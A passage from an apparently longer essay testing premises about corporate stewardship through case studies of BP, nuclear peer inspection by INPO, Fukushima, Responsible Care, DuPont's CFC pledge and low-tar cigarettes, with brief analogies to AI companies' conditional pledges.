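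BP's record doesn't show that other refiners are safe. Baker and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion" that the faults they found were limited to BP, and in April 2010 a fire at a Tesoro refinery in Washington state killed seven workers.

The evidence against BP before 2010 was much weaker offshore. The commission describes BP's recent record in the Gulf as "reportedly excellent". It lists 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which a company lost control of a well. BP companies appear five times, as often as Apache, a much smaller producer, while Shell appears once and ExxonMobil not at all. But four of BP's five accidents happened within a year, in 2001 and 2002, and the list does not adjust for how many wells each company drilled. Nobody could have predicted from it that BP would have the next disaster.

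ExxonMobil was much slower than BP to accept the case for action on climate change, but it introduced a strict safety system after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. The system covered everything from plant design to accident investigation. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission calls the reported improvements impressive, though it relies heavily on the company's own figures and its chief executive's testimony. A motorist who judged the two companies by their positions on climate would have chosen BP as the more responsible, though ExxonMobil probably ran its plants more carefully.

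Candour about climate change and safe refineries need not go together. A chief executive can change a company's position on climate science with a speech, but safe refineries need years of maintenance money and managers who want to hear bad news. The public heard the speech and saw the sunburst logo but could not see the overdue repairs. BP's reputation was therefore partly deserved, because the company had been candid about climate change, but it was no evidence that its refineries were safe. For those refineries, premise 2 looks false.

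### The pledge to produce less oil

In August 2020 BP went much further than it had under Browne. Under Bernard Looney, then its chief executive, it promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent, or at least a million barrels a day, by 2030. S&P Global (2020) reported that this would leave about 1.5 million barrels a day. Looney expected 40 to 50 percent of BP's investment to go outside oil and gas by 2030. This was no longer "additional", because BP was promising to produce less of the dangerous product, at a cost to its main business.

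The benefit to the climate would have been smaller than the headline figure suggested. BP planned to reduce its output "through active portfolio management", which in the oil business largely means selling fields. A field that BP sells can keep producing for its new owner, as Talisman's did in Sudan. Cancelling new projects would have done more, and BP also promised not to explore in new countries.

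BP reduced the planned cut to 25 percent in February 2023 and abandoned it altogether in February 2025, less than five years after making the pledge. AFP's *BP ditches climate targets in pivot back to oil and gas* (2025) describes the abandoned emissions targets as "once industry-leading". BP now aimed to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, at least 50 percent more than it had planned in 2020. It raised oil and gas investment to $10 billion a year and cut spending on its "transition" businesses by more than $5 billion, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, according to interactive investor's *All change as BP talks up long-term returns*. Transition spending is still 10 to 15 percent of BP's total budget, a larger share than low-carbon projects received in 2020, although the two categories may not match exactly.

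According to the BOE Report (2025), Murray Auchincloss, Looney's successor, said that demand for oil and gas was "stronger than we would have envisioned five years ago". In a speech published by BP (2025), he told shareholders that the company's optimism about a fast transition had been misplaced and that "we went too far and too fast". He had a point, because a company that stops pumping oil people still want loses sales to others and may do little for the climate. But by his account, BP had promised to shrink its oil business because it expected the world to need less oil. That promise would have been easiest to keep if demand fell anyway. BP dropped it when demand held up and keeping it became expensive, which is when Premise 6 requires a company to hold back.

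The investors who wanted BP to produce more oil had also gained influence. The activist hedge fund Elliott Management took a stake in BP in February 2025, and Meg O'Neill, chief executive since April 2026, has kept oil and gas as the priority. Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026) reports that in October 2026 BP announced a charge of $3 billion to $4.5 billion against its transition businesses, while conflict in the Middle East was raising its earnings from oil. O'Neill will present her own strategy on 15 December.

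## How nuclear operators inspect one another, and whether good standards spread

In September 1977 a safety valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, went against his training, worked out what was happening and prevented any damage. Eighteen months later the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania faced essentially the same failure, misread it, and let part of the core melt. Devanney, a blogger who argues for much cheaper nuclear power, says nobody had passed Derivan's experience on to the rest of the industry.

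Premise 3 is that a careful firm raises other firms' standards. In this case, a good practice did not spread even though sharing it would have cost almost nothing. After the accident, American nuclear operators set up an organisation to spread such lessons, and its record is some of the best evidence that operators can greatly raise one another's standards.

The Three Mile Island accident of 28 March 1979 had no detectable effect on anyone's health, but it brought nuclear development in the United States to a halt, according to Claims Journal. The halt hurt the utilities that ran their plants well along with the one that had not. Utilities also share financial risk, in what Devanney calls "a suicide pact". Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, the owners of all the country's reactors share the cost of a large accident at any one of them.

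A disaster at one nuclear operator threatened all the others, so the best operators had a selfish reason to improve the worst. In most industries, a competitor's disaster is at least partly an opportunity. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of the nuclear industry's recovery, takes its title from this predicament. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, in which companies hold one another to shared standards as members of a community.

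### How INPO works

The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident had found that obeying the rules was not enough, and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since.

A team of 15 to 20 people inspects each plant about every two years. Some work for INPO, and others are operators and engineers from other utilities, who take what they learn back to their own companies. They watch the control-room crew handle emergencies on a simulator and examine maintenance, training and management. The plant then receives a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a "substantially reduced" margin of safety), according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

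INPO gives the rating privately to the utility's chief executive. The chief executives also meet to discuss the results, and those with poorly rated plants must explain themselves to the others. Michael Morris, who ran the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear reactors, "and less so" at two of his coal-fired units. The difference suggests that his attention to the reactors came more from INPO's pressure than from his own character.

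INPO also has some power to punish. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, sees the inspection reports, and a plant's rating affects its premiums. INPO can also suspend a member, which would make insurance hard to get, though by 2007 it had never needed to. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

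The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can fine or close them, backs up INPO. INPO asks for more than the legal minimum that the NRC enforces. If INPO finds a violation that a utility has not reported, INPO must make sure the NRC hears of it.

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators elsewhere copied the idea by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Its members also review one another's plants.

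### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest early case was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the case in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. The letter is public because Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that the plant was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a team back to check on progress. In late 1986 the rating improved slightly, to 4.

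On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company later told INPO that essentially all the control-room operators faced allegations of sleeping or inattention. Some had played video games, and at least one witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO had complained for years about poor supervision, but the tip that led to the shutdown came from engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make its operators more professional. They told the company first and went to the NRC when that had no effect.

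INPO identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but peer pressure failed to fix it. INPO also needed the company's consent to find out how bad things had been. When it asked to see the records of the company's internal investigation, the company refused at first and agreed only after a long argument.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. In September 1987 it rated Peach Bottom 5 again. The company was still blaming the operators, but Pate blamed the executives in his letter, writing that a culture that ignored problems had developed "from the top down". He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the NRC and the utilities that co-owned the plant. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, and the chief executive retired in April. The campaign group TMIA calls his retirement a direct result of INPO's criticism. NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) records that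 his successor met NRC officials that month and accepted that the shutdown order had been necessary.

The NRC had also objected that the company's recovery plan ignored failings at headquarters, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. But INPO could tell a board of directors, with the authority of the rest of the industry, that its executives were the problem, while the NRC could keep the plant closed, which by the company's estimate cost it $300 million. The NRC's fine was only $1.25 million, although Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described it as the largest in the agency's history.

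### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors have improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced about 63 percent of its maximum possible output and had six or seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, reports an industry median capability factor, a similar measure of availability, above 93 percent. It also reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years.

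Some of these figures are weak evidence of the chance of a disaster. High output is mainly good for profits, although a plant that keeps breaking down is probably poorly maintained. Industrial accident rates have the weakness that misled BP. Emergency shutdowns are a better guide because each one means something has gone wrong with the plant or its operation.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience with reactors that were new to many of them in 1979. Devanney attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity, since the country had built more power stations than it needed. He credits INPO with much of the rest, including shorter shutdowns for refuelling. INPO's ratings don't measure its effect, because it has raised its standards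 over the years and the number of plants with a 1 or 2 has stayed about the same. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

One narrower example suggests that the effect is modest. Shutdowns caused by faulty electrical generators rose from about two a year to about five, and in 2004 INPO began sending specialists to inspect each plant's generators. Three years later INPO, which had every reason to report a better result, said only that the trend had stabilised and "may be beginning to improve".

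NRC staff who had run similar inspections also told congressional auditors that INPO's were more comprehensive, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The NRC was impressed enough to cut back its own inspections of plant management, from ten plants in 1981 to between three and six a year from 1982. If a regulator does less when an industry starts to police itself, the public gains less from the industry's inspections than it seems to. By 1991, however, GAO found no sign that the NRC was still substituting INPO's inspections for its own.

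### Secret ratings and a hole in a reactor lid

INPO does not publish its ratings or reports. NRC inspectors stationed at a plant may read them, but under the rules GAO examined, they could not take copies or base enforcement on them. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

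INPO argues that its inspections work because they are secret. Staff speak more freely if their words won't appear in a newspaper, and a utility that fears public criticism will defend itself and aim for bare compliance. The frankness of Pate's letter supports this argument. But secrecy also stops the public from learning which companies are careful. Members may not use INPO's information to gain a competitive advantage, so an operator rated 1 cannot advertise it. INPO may therefore raise standards without helping anyone judge an operator's stewardship claim. The NRC does publish its own assessments. Davies (2026) reported in *Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category* that five of the country's 95 reactors fell into the second of the NRC's five categories for 2025.

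INPO's worst known failure was at Davis-Besse, the plant where Derivan had worked. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. The corrosion had gone on for several years, so INPO's inspectors had almost certainly visited while the hole was growing. The NRC had missed it too, and had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks.

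INPO wrote in 2007 that no plant had received a 5, its lowest rating, for over a decade. Davis-Besse therefore did not receive one in those years, although the hole in its reactor's lid had substantially reduced its margin of safety. The inspectors were judging how well people ran the plant, and a team can judge that well and still miss a badly corroded component.

Afterwards, INPO sent every plant a report on what had gone wrong, with recommendations, and its teams then checked that each plant had acted on them. INPO also drew on the event in *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), where it told operators not to proceed in the face of uncertainty. Probably the clearest sign of what INPO changed is that by 2002 the industry had a way to make everyone study a near miss, whereas it had learned nothing from one at Davis-Besse in 1977.

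### Two Japanese companies and one tsunami

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 caused a tsunami that hit two nuclear plants on Japan's north-east coast. Tohoku Electric had built one of them, Onagawa, 14.8 metres above sea level. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre and the water rose to about 13 metres, so the water stopped less than a metre below the site. Seawater got into a basement and disabled some emergency equipment, but all three reactors shut down safely.

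At Fukushima Daiichi, about 120 kilometres to the south, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had cut down a much higher bluff and built its first four reactors only 10 metres above sea level. The tsunami there was 14 metres (46 feet) high, according to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015). It flooded generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

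Onagawa was built high largely because Yanosuke Hirai, a Tohoku Electric executive who knew the coast's history of tsunamis, pressed for a higher site than the estimates of the time required. TEPCO could hardly have copied him, because it began building Fukushima Daiichi in 1967, before Tohoku Electric had settled its own plans. But it could later have added sea walls and watertight doors, or moved generators uphill. One air-cooled generator that stayed dry saved the plant's fifth and sixth reactors.

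TEPCO had reason to consider such changes. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked for more study and did not build defences. They had some grounds for doubt, since the calculation rested on a disputed government forecast and an accepted industry method gave less than 6 metres. Japanese courts later acquitted the former executives of criminal negligence. Still, a neighbouring company had long thought a much larger safety margin was worth paying for.

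Nobody with power over TEPCO made it follow Onagawa's example. Both companies belonged to WANO, but before 2011 WANO's reviews covered how people ran a plant and largely ignored its design. Japan's nuclear regulator was weak, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2012 accused it of colluding with the industry. Shortly before the disaster, the owner of Tokai, a third plant on the coast, raised the wall around its seawater pumps. It was responding to a new tsunami estimate from the local prefecture rather than to Onagawa's example, and the higher wall kept the water away from most of the pumps.

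An accident at either company would also hurt the other, though neither seems to have acted on this. After the disaster all of Japan's reactors shut down, and none of Onagawa's restarted until 2024. Tohoku Electric lost 13 years of production from a plant that had withstood the tsunami. Japan's nuclear industry created a stronger body for peer inspection after the disaster, as the American industry had done after Three Mile Island.

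American operators have also resisted some good foreign standards. After 1979 European regulators began to require filters that remove radioactivity from gas vented by an overheating reactor. American and Japanese regulators did not, according to Physics Today's *the past and future of nuclear regulation*, and the American industry thought the filters too expensive. Unfiltered gas from Fukushima contaminated so much land that about 100,000 people had to move. NRC staff then recommended filters, at $15 million to $20 million a reactor, but the commissioners did not require them. INPO has been good at spreading better training and maintenance, which often pay for themselves by keeping a plant running, whereas a filter pays off only if there is a disaster.

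### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also had a disaster that threatened all its members. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. Members largely assessed their own progress. At first the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for falling short.

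Many chemical companies never joined the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which is impossible for INPO. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government, weighted each chemical by how harmful it is, and adjusted for a plant's size and line of business. Members did not clean up faster than non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly.

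Copying by non-members may have hidden a real standard-setting effect, but it can't explain why the members fell behind, because it could at most have closed the gap between the two groups. King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of sanctions, which lets a company benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the work to others.

Later research is more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) corrected for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 percent. In a companion study, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent. The reason for the difference may be that an explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, while slightly more pollution harms only the people who live near the plant. From the mid-2000s, the association required its members to have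 their management systems certified by outside auditors.

### Why INPO is hard to copy

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, explained the model to the Deepwater Horizon commission in 2010, but in 2015 he gave a talk on why other industries can't replicate it. Electric utilities mostly served separate regions, so they competed little. They used nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets to protect from a visiting inspector. A single crisis had also frightened all of them.

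Ellis gives some credit to the strong leadership of William Lee of Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that made membership compulsory. Lee's role is the best support the nuclear case offers for a stewardship claim, because a respected company may have been better placed than an outsider to persuade the other operators. But Lee helped create an inspection body rather than relying on Duke's example. It could inspect every operator, including Duke, and report a bad result to the operator's board and insurer. A careful firm that wants to raise standards in this way has to accept the same inspections as its rivals.

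AI companies lack most of the advantages on Ellis's list. They compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so inspection by rivals is much harder to arrange than inspection by outside evaluators.

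## DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

In 1975 DuPont, the American chemical company and the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), said it would stop making them if the evidence showed that they did harm. This was a conditional pledge, a promise to stop or hold back if a stated condition is met, much like the one premise 6 requires. DuPont eventually kept its promise, whereas BP gave up its promise to produce less oil once keeping it became expensive. But DuPont took thirteen years to announce that it would stop, and for most of that time it led the opposition to limits on CFCs.

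Ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere breaks CFCs apart and releases their chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and can damage crops.

### From the first warning to the Montreal Protocol

DuPont reminded Congress in 2007 that it had introduced CFCs in the 1930s as a safer alternative to refrigerants such as ammonia. CFCs don't burn and have low toxicity, and by the 1970s manufacturers also used them in spray cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

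In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis that CFCs were rising into the stratosphere and destroying ozone. *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019) dates DuPont's first public promise to the same year. The best-known version appeared in a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, quotes the company as saying it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" should "reputable evidence show that some fluorocarbons cause a health hazard through depletion of ..."

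DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the hypothesis. DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that industries contributing $8 billion a year to the economy depended on CFCs. Some of its customers acted before the results came in. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans. Other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American regulators then phased out most CFC spray cans. European governments rejected this approach, and Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban.

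In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to regulate the other uses of CFCs and eventually to ban them. The National Academy of Sciences had forecast that CFCs would destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to resist the proposal. The threat of regulation soon faded, because the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little sympathy for new rules and the forecasts were becoming less alarming. An industry paper of October 1981, now in the United Nations Environment Programme's archive, put the expected loss at about 6 percent, down from about 10 percent a year earlier. By 1983 the academy's own figure was 2 to 4 percent.

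At about this time DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. It had spent some $70 million on this research in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. In 1980 it had published its finding that several alternatives were environmentally acceptable and physically suitable for some uses. But they cost more to make. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that they "could never hope to compete" while customers could still buy CFCs.

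In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole, a severe thinning over Antarctica each spring that nobody had predicted. World production of CFCs, which had fallen after the restrictions on spray cans, was returning to its earlier peak. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to study the effects of continued growth in production, and found that it would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. That September DuPont broke with the rest of the industry and called for an international agreement to limit emissions, while maintaining that current levels posed no immediate hazard. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFCs by about half by the end of the century.

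### Twenty days in March 1988

In February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Heckert refused in a letter of 4 March. He wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". In his view nobody could yet measure how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

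On 15 March NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Steed and McFarland advised DuPont to cut back. In less than a week its senior managers agreed to stop making CFCs altogether, and they announced the decision on 24 March.

Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC business, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company would complete an "orderly transition" by the turn of the century. It was relying heavily on a new refrigerant, HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the safety tests would take at least five years and might fail. Another promising substitute, a solvent for the electronics industry, had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont was nevertheless going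 well beyond the Montreal Protocol. The head of the EPA did not call for a complete phase-out until that September, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### What DuPont left out of the pledge

DuPont did not say in 1975 how much ozone loss would count as a health hazard, how certain the evidence had to be, or whether a forecast would be enough without measured losses. It set no date for a review and appointed no outside judge, so it would decide for itself whether it had to give up one of its own products. AI companies' conditional pledges raise the same question of who decides whether the conditions have been met.

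If a forecast of ozone loss was enough reason to stop making CFCs, DuPont arguably should have acted by 1980, when the academy expected a 16 percent loss. But in 1979 the company still said that "No ozone depletion has ever been detected", and Heckert's letter nine years later also relied on what scientists had measured. Under that standard, DuPont could keep producing CFCs until scientists measured damage.

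For CFCs this was a particularly bad standard. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. By the time anyone could measure the damage, the air already held CFCs that would cause much more of it, and nobody could remove them. DuPont partly accepted this in 1986, when it said that an adequate understanding of the science was many years away and that limiting emissions in the meantime would be prudent. Scientists and environmentalists could have made the same argument in 1975.

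Heckert's refusal is hard to defend even if only measurements count as evidence. In 1987, research aircraft found chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction that destroys ozone, in the air over Antarctica. Maxwell and Briscoe consider this definitive proof that chlorine caused the hole. McFarland, a DuPont scientist, was also the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, and probably knew roughly what it would report by the time Heckert wrote to the senators. McFarland may not have been free to tell him.

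Some of the thirteen years' delay was reasonable. The forecasts improved in the early 1980s, and an impartial judge who saw the estimate fall from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent might also have waited. DuPont's decision to stop work on substitutes is harder to defend, because that work would have made the pledge affordable to keep. In 1986 DuPont said it could introduce alternatives in volume about five years after it had an incentive to do so. If it had continued the work in 1981, it might have had them nearly ready by 1986, although its customers would still have needed new equipment.

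DuPont's best defence is that stopping alone might have achieved little. It had about a quarter of the world's production capacity, and the ban on spray cans had left American factories with spare capacity. Competitors could have supplied many of its customers, as premise 1 supposes. But DuPont's promise did not depend on what competitors did. If they were the obstacle, DuPont could have kept the spirit of the promise by asking governments to make all producers stop at once, but until 1986 it used its influence to prevent that.

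### Science, profit or fear of regulation

DuPont said it had followed the science. "As soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act," Heckert recalled. Another executive, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that in the week of the decision nobody had discussed how it would affect the company's finances.

Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, think the company had already considered the finances in 1986. The two most common CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. Prices had stagnated, and large customers got big discounts. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and they were hard enough to make that only a few large chemical companies could compete. Refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so customers would pay the higher price, but only if they could no longer buy cheap CFCs. A worldwide limit would therefore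 create a market that DuPont could not create by itself. Glas later saw "tremendous market potential" in it. Some observers have also suggested that DuPont wanted to replace products whose patents had expired, but its officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that this played no part.

Maxwell and Briscoe give as much weight to the threat of American regulation. By 1986 Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The EPA said that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. After its experience with spray cans, DuPont had reason to fear another American rule that left European producers free to carry on. An international treaty would bind those producers too, and would probably be milder than a domestic rule.

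DuPont's positions in 1980 and 1986 are the best evidence against the claim that it simply followed the science. In 1980 the academy's forecast was grim, and DuPont fought regulation. When it came out for worldwide limits in 1986, it said that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years, and that computer models predicted no significant change for several decades unless emissions grew rapidly. Its statement did not mention the ozone hole. By DuPont's own account, the science was less alarming when it supported limits than when it had opposed them. Regulation had become much more likely in between, though renewed growth in CFC production had also given DuPont's scientists a real reason to worry.

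Profit doesn't explain DuPont's promise in March 1988 very well either. The substitutes were no more profitable on 24 March than on 4 March, when Heckert refused to stop making CFCs. The important change was the panel's report, and DuPont's scientists responded to it within days. But DuPont's managers also knew the report would bring tougher rules, so the timing doesn't show whether the company was persuaded by the evidence or acted because it expected regulation. Its internal papers from that week might show which.

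If DuPont had mainly wanted to sell substitutes, it should have wanted CFCs to disappear quickly. But in the negotiations before Montreal it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. That preference makes more sense for a company trying to avoid a fast American ban than for one in a hurry to open a new market. The substitutes were also a gamble, because many might fail their safety tests. Fear of regulation probably explains the change of policy in 1986 better than profit does, and the panel's report explains the timing of the final decision. Both decisions were easier because DuPont expected to profit from the substitutes and earned only 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs.

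Falkner is more interested in what happened after 1987, and he stresses the role of the companies that used CFCs. Electronics manufacturers had insisted that they needed the solvent CFC-113, and chemical companies doubted that they could find a replacement soon. Then AT&T and a partner announced in 1988 that a naturally derived product could replace it. Other manufacturers changed their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning at all. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. None of this was part of DuPont's plan, and Maxwell and Briscoe write that it undercut the most profitable part of the company's remaining CFC business.

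The makers of refrigerators and air conditioners moved much more slowly, because they worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a new refrigerant. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Falkner's evidence is compatible with the other explanations of DuPont's decisions, and it helps to explain why governments could tighten the treaty so quickly and why DuPont deserves only part of the credit.

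### What the treaty achieved

Governments had doubted that a complete phase-out was technically possible until DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it was planning one. Hoechst, Germany's biggest producer, announced its support for an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and later set an earlier date than DuPont's. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. By 1991 DuPont had changed sides, and its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the American timetable. The company planned to stop production in 1994, but the US government, under pressure from carmakers whose air conditioners still needed CFCs, asked it to continue for another year.

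The Montreal Protocol has worked. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, the head of the Ozone Secretariat told a meeting of the treaty's members in November 2026. The size of the ozone hole still varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. But NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, quotes a NASA veteran's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level.

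According to WMO's summary of the 2022 international scientific assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic date is 70 years after the deadline for developed countries to stop making CFCs. The full version of the next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026. It may have to allow for a gap in the treaty, which exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research published in April 2026 which found that this use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Leaks from this use could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

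DuPont's first substitutes for CFCs were HCFCs, which damage ozone much less but still damage it. The next were HFCs, such as HFC-134a, which don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs too, in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. CFCs also warm the climate, so replacing them was still a large gain. But HFCs were the third family of refrigerants in a row, after CFCs and HCFCs, that companies sold as the safer choice and governments later had to restrict.

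Household refrigerators could also be cooled with hydrocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer and do little harm to the climate. In 1992 the campaign group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used them. German manufacturers opposed the idea at first, but by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the country's household market. They made no headway in the United States, largely because of safety rules about flammable refrigerants.

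### When DuPont's lead was useful

INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a case written for business students, asks why DuPont did not use science, innovation and cooperation with government to solve the CFC problem in the early 1970s. DuPont was the leading CFC producer, and by 1975 it had made its promise. Its chairman at the time, Irving Shapiro, was unusually willing to work with regulators, and in 1976 he told a senior colleague to help Congress and the EPA draft a law on toxic chemicals. A public commitment and a good relationship with government were not enough to make DuPont solve the problem.

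One obstacle was that DuPont had no substitute it could sell. It had found suitable chemicals by 1980, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were available. A binding rule removed that obstacle by making CFCs scarce. The rule also had to cover DuPont's rivals, or they would have taken its customers, just as European producers had gained from the American ban on CFCs in spray cans. DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol depended on assurances that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

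DuPont's most valuable contribution was therefore to help governments adopt the rule. When it broke with the industry in 1986 and again in 1988, opponents of limits lost their strongest ally and found it hard to argue that a phase-out was impossible. A smaller producer probably could not have had as much influence on the standard. But DuPont had used the same influence against regulation from 1975 to 1986. A fair estimate of the public benefit of its leadership has to subtract the effect of that delay, and nobody knows how much sooner governments would have acted if the largest producer had been neutral.

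DuPont's interests also had to match the public's, and they did only in part. Both gained from replacing CFCs with something less harmful. But DuPont wanted the replacements to be chemicals it could make, and it hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, which also damage the ozone layer. It argued, with some justification, that users would keep using CFCs if regulators threatened the alternatives too soon. By the 1992 negotiations, DuPont was again helping to slow the removal of an ozone-damaging chemical. American chemical companies and their customers lobbied to keep HCFCs in use for a long time, and governments agreed to let large buildings use them in air conditioners until 2030.

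## Filter and low-tar cigarettes sold as safer

DuPont's substitutes harmed the ozone layer less than CFCs did, but low-tar cigarettes, though sold as safer, seem to have been as dangerous as the cigarettes they replaced. A product like that gives no support to premise 4, the one about replacement.

In the early 1950s researchers showed that smokers ran a much higher risk of lung cancer and that tobacco tar painted on the backs of mice could cause tumours. Many smokers quit. Cigarette makers responded with filters, which they advertised as a scientific advance. According to *Illusion of filtration*, a study of the industry's documents, only 1.4 percent of cigarettes sold in the United States in 1952 had a filter tip. By the end of the decade the share was over 40 percent, and it had reached 97 percent by the time the National Cancer Institute published *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes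 with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), the fullest official review of whether such cigarettes were safer.

### What the machine measured

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, specified a standard test for tar and nicotine. A machine smoked each brand, taking a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute. Over about 50 years the average tar reading of American cigarettes fell by more than 60 percent.

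Filters and changes to the tobacco and paper produced part of the fall, and ventilation was another important cause. Manufacturers cut tiny holes in the paper around the filter, so that each puff drew in air that diluted the smoke. More or larger holes gave a lower reading. The machine left the holes open, but a smoker's lips or fingers could easily cover them.

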